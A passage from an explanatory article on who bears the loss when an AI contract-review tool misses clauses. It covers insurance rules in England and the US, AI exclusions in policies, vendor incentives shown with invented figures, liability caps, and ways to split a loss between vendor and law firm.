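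Whether insurance covers those claims depends heavily on where the firm practises. In England, solicitors must carry at least £2 million or £3 million of cover per claim, depending on how the firm is set up, and the regulator restricts what insurers may exclude. Most American states do not require lawyers to have malpractice insurance, and insurers have more freedom over its terms. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion, intended for several kinds of professional and management policy, for claims arising from any use of AI. A firm whose policy contained such a clause could have to pay the whole £180,000 itself.

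Clyde & Co advise insurers to check how their policies expressly address AI. That advice is about medical cover, but law firms should make the same check as policyholders before renewal. A policy that does not mention AI may well cover a negligent review, since the claim is for the lawyer's carelessness and the tool is incidental. The firm should also describe its use of AI accurately when applying for cover, because an insurer may contest a claim if the firm left out something important.

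### Does blaming the user get the tool fixed?

Liability gives a law firm good reason to be careful about things it controls. The firm in the opening example knew which customers mattered most to its client, and the vendor did not. Only the firm could decide to have a lawyer read those customers' contracts. If vendors paid for every loss, firms would have less reason to have lawyers check.

A law firm cannot repair a vendor's search tool that skips scanned schedules. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers, each paying £50,000 a year, and the fault causes them 20 losses of £180,000 each every year. The repair would cost £500,000.

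- The losses come to £3.6 million a year, so the repair is clearly worth making.
- Spread across all the customers, the expected loss is £3,600 a firm, or about 7% of the subscription. Few firms would notice it or change vendor over it.
- If all 20 unlucky firms traced the fault, proved a breach and recovered up to the cap, the vendor would pay £1 million and would save money by making the repair.
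- If only two of them managed it, the vendor would pay £100,000, and it would be cheaper to leave the fault alone.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the vendor's incentive depends on how many customers discover the cause of a loss. A firm often can't tell whether the fault lies in the search, the model or a badly written playbook, and its insurer may prefer a quiet settlement to an expensive investigation. Raising the liability cap would help only the firms that get as far as making a claim.

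Publicity could give the vendor a stronger reason to repair the fault. If news of it led 11 of the 1,000 firms to cancel, the vendor would lose £550,000 a year, more than the cost of the repair. Professional liability can create the same pressure if it makes firms test their tools and compare findings. So far, it seems mostly to have made them write policies for their own staff.

English law may also discourage vendors from updating their tools. The taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has issued updates to address risks of harm. A&O Shearman recognise this danger but expect vendors to worry more about claims over faults they leave unrepaired. They are probably right about legal vendors, which have to update their products anyway to keep up with competitors.

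A court can reduce the damages that a developer owes if the user ignored its instructions or failed to act when errors first appeared. A vendor can therefore reduce its liability by telling users to check everything, which costs far less than improving the tool. Such a general warning does not help lawyers know where to look for errors. A useful warning would identify a specific weakness, such as the tool's inability to read handwritten amendments.

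Making vendors liable for every miss would create different problems. A vendor that paid for missed clauses but not for false alarms would set its tool to flag nearly everything, and its customers would waste time reviewing contracts that had nothing wrong with them. It would also have to charge every customer for the risks of those doing the largest deals, so a five-lawyer firm that checks small supply agreements would subsidise firms that handle billion-pound acquisitions.

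A more sensible contract would divide the loss according to what each side controls. The vendor could accept a much higher cap, say ten times the annual fee, for failures that only it can prevent, such as pages the software dropped without warning, an unannounced model change or a false claim about test results. The firm would remain responsible for its playbook, its choice of which contracts to read and its decision to use the tool. In the opening example, a £500,000 cap would have covered the firm's whole £180,000 loss if it was caused by the software skipping a schedule.

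Large firms may be able to negotiate terms like these, but a small firm usually has to accept what the vendor offers. Its insurer is in a stronger position. An insurer that covers 500 firms could notice that three claims in a year involved the same product, a pattern no single firm would see. It could then charge firms that use the product more until the vendor fixes it.
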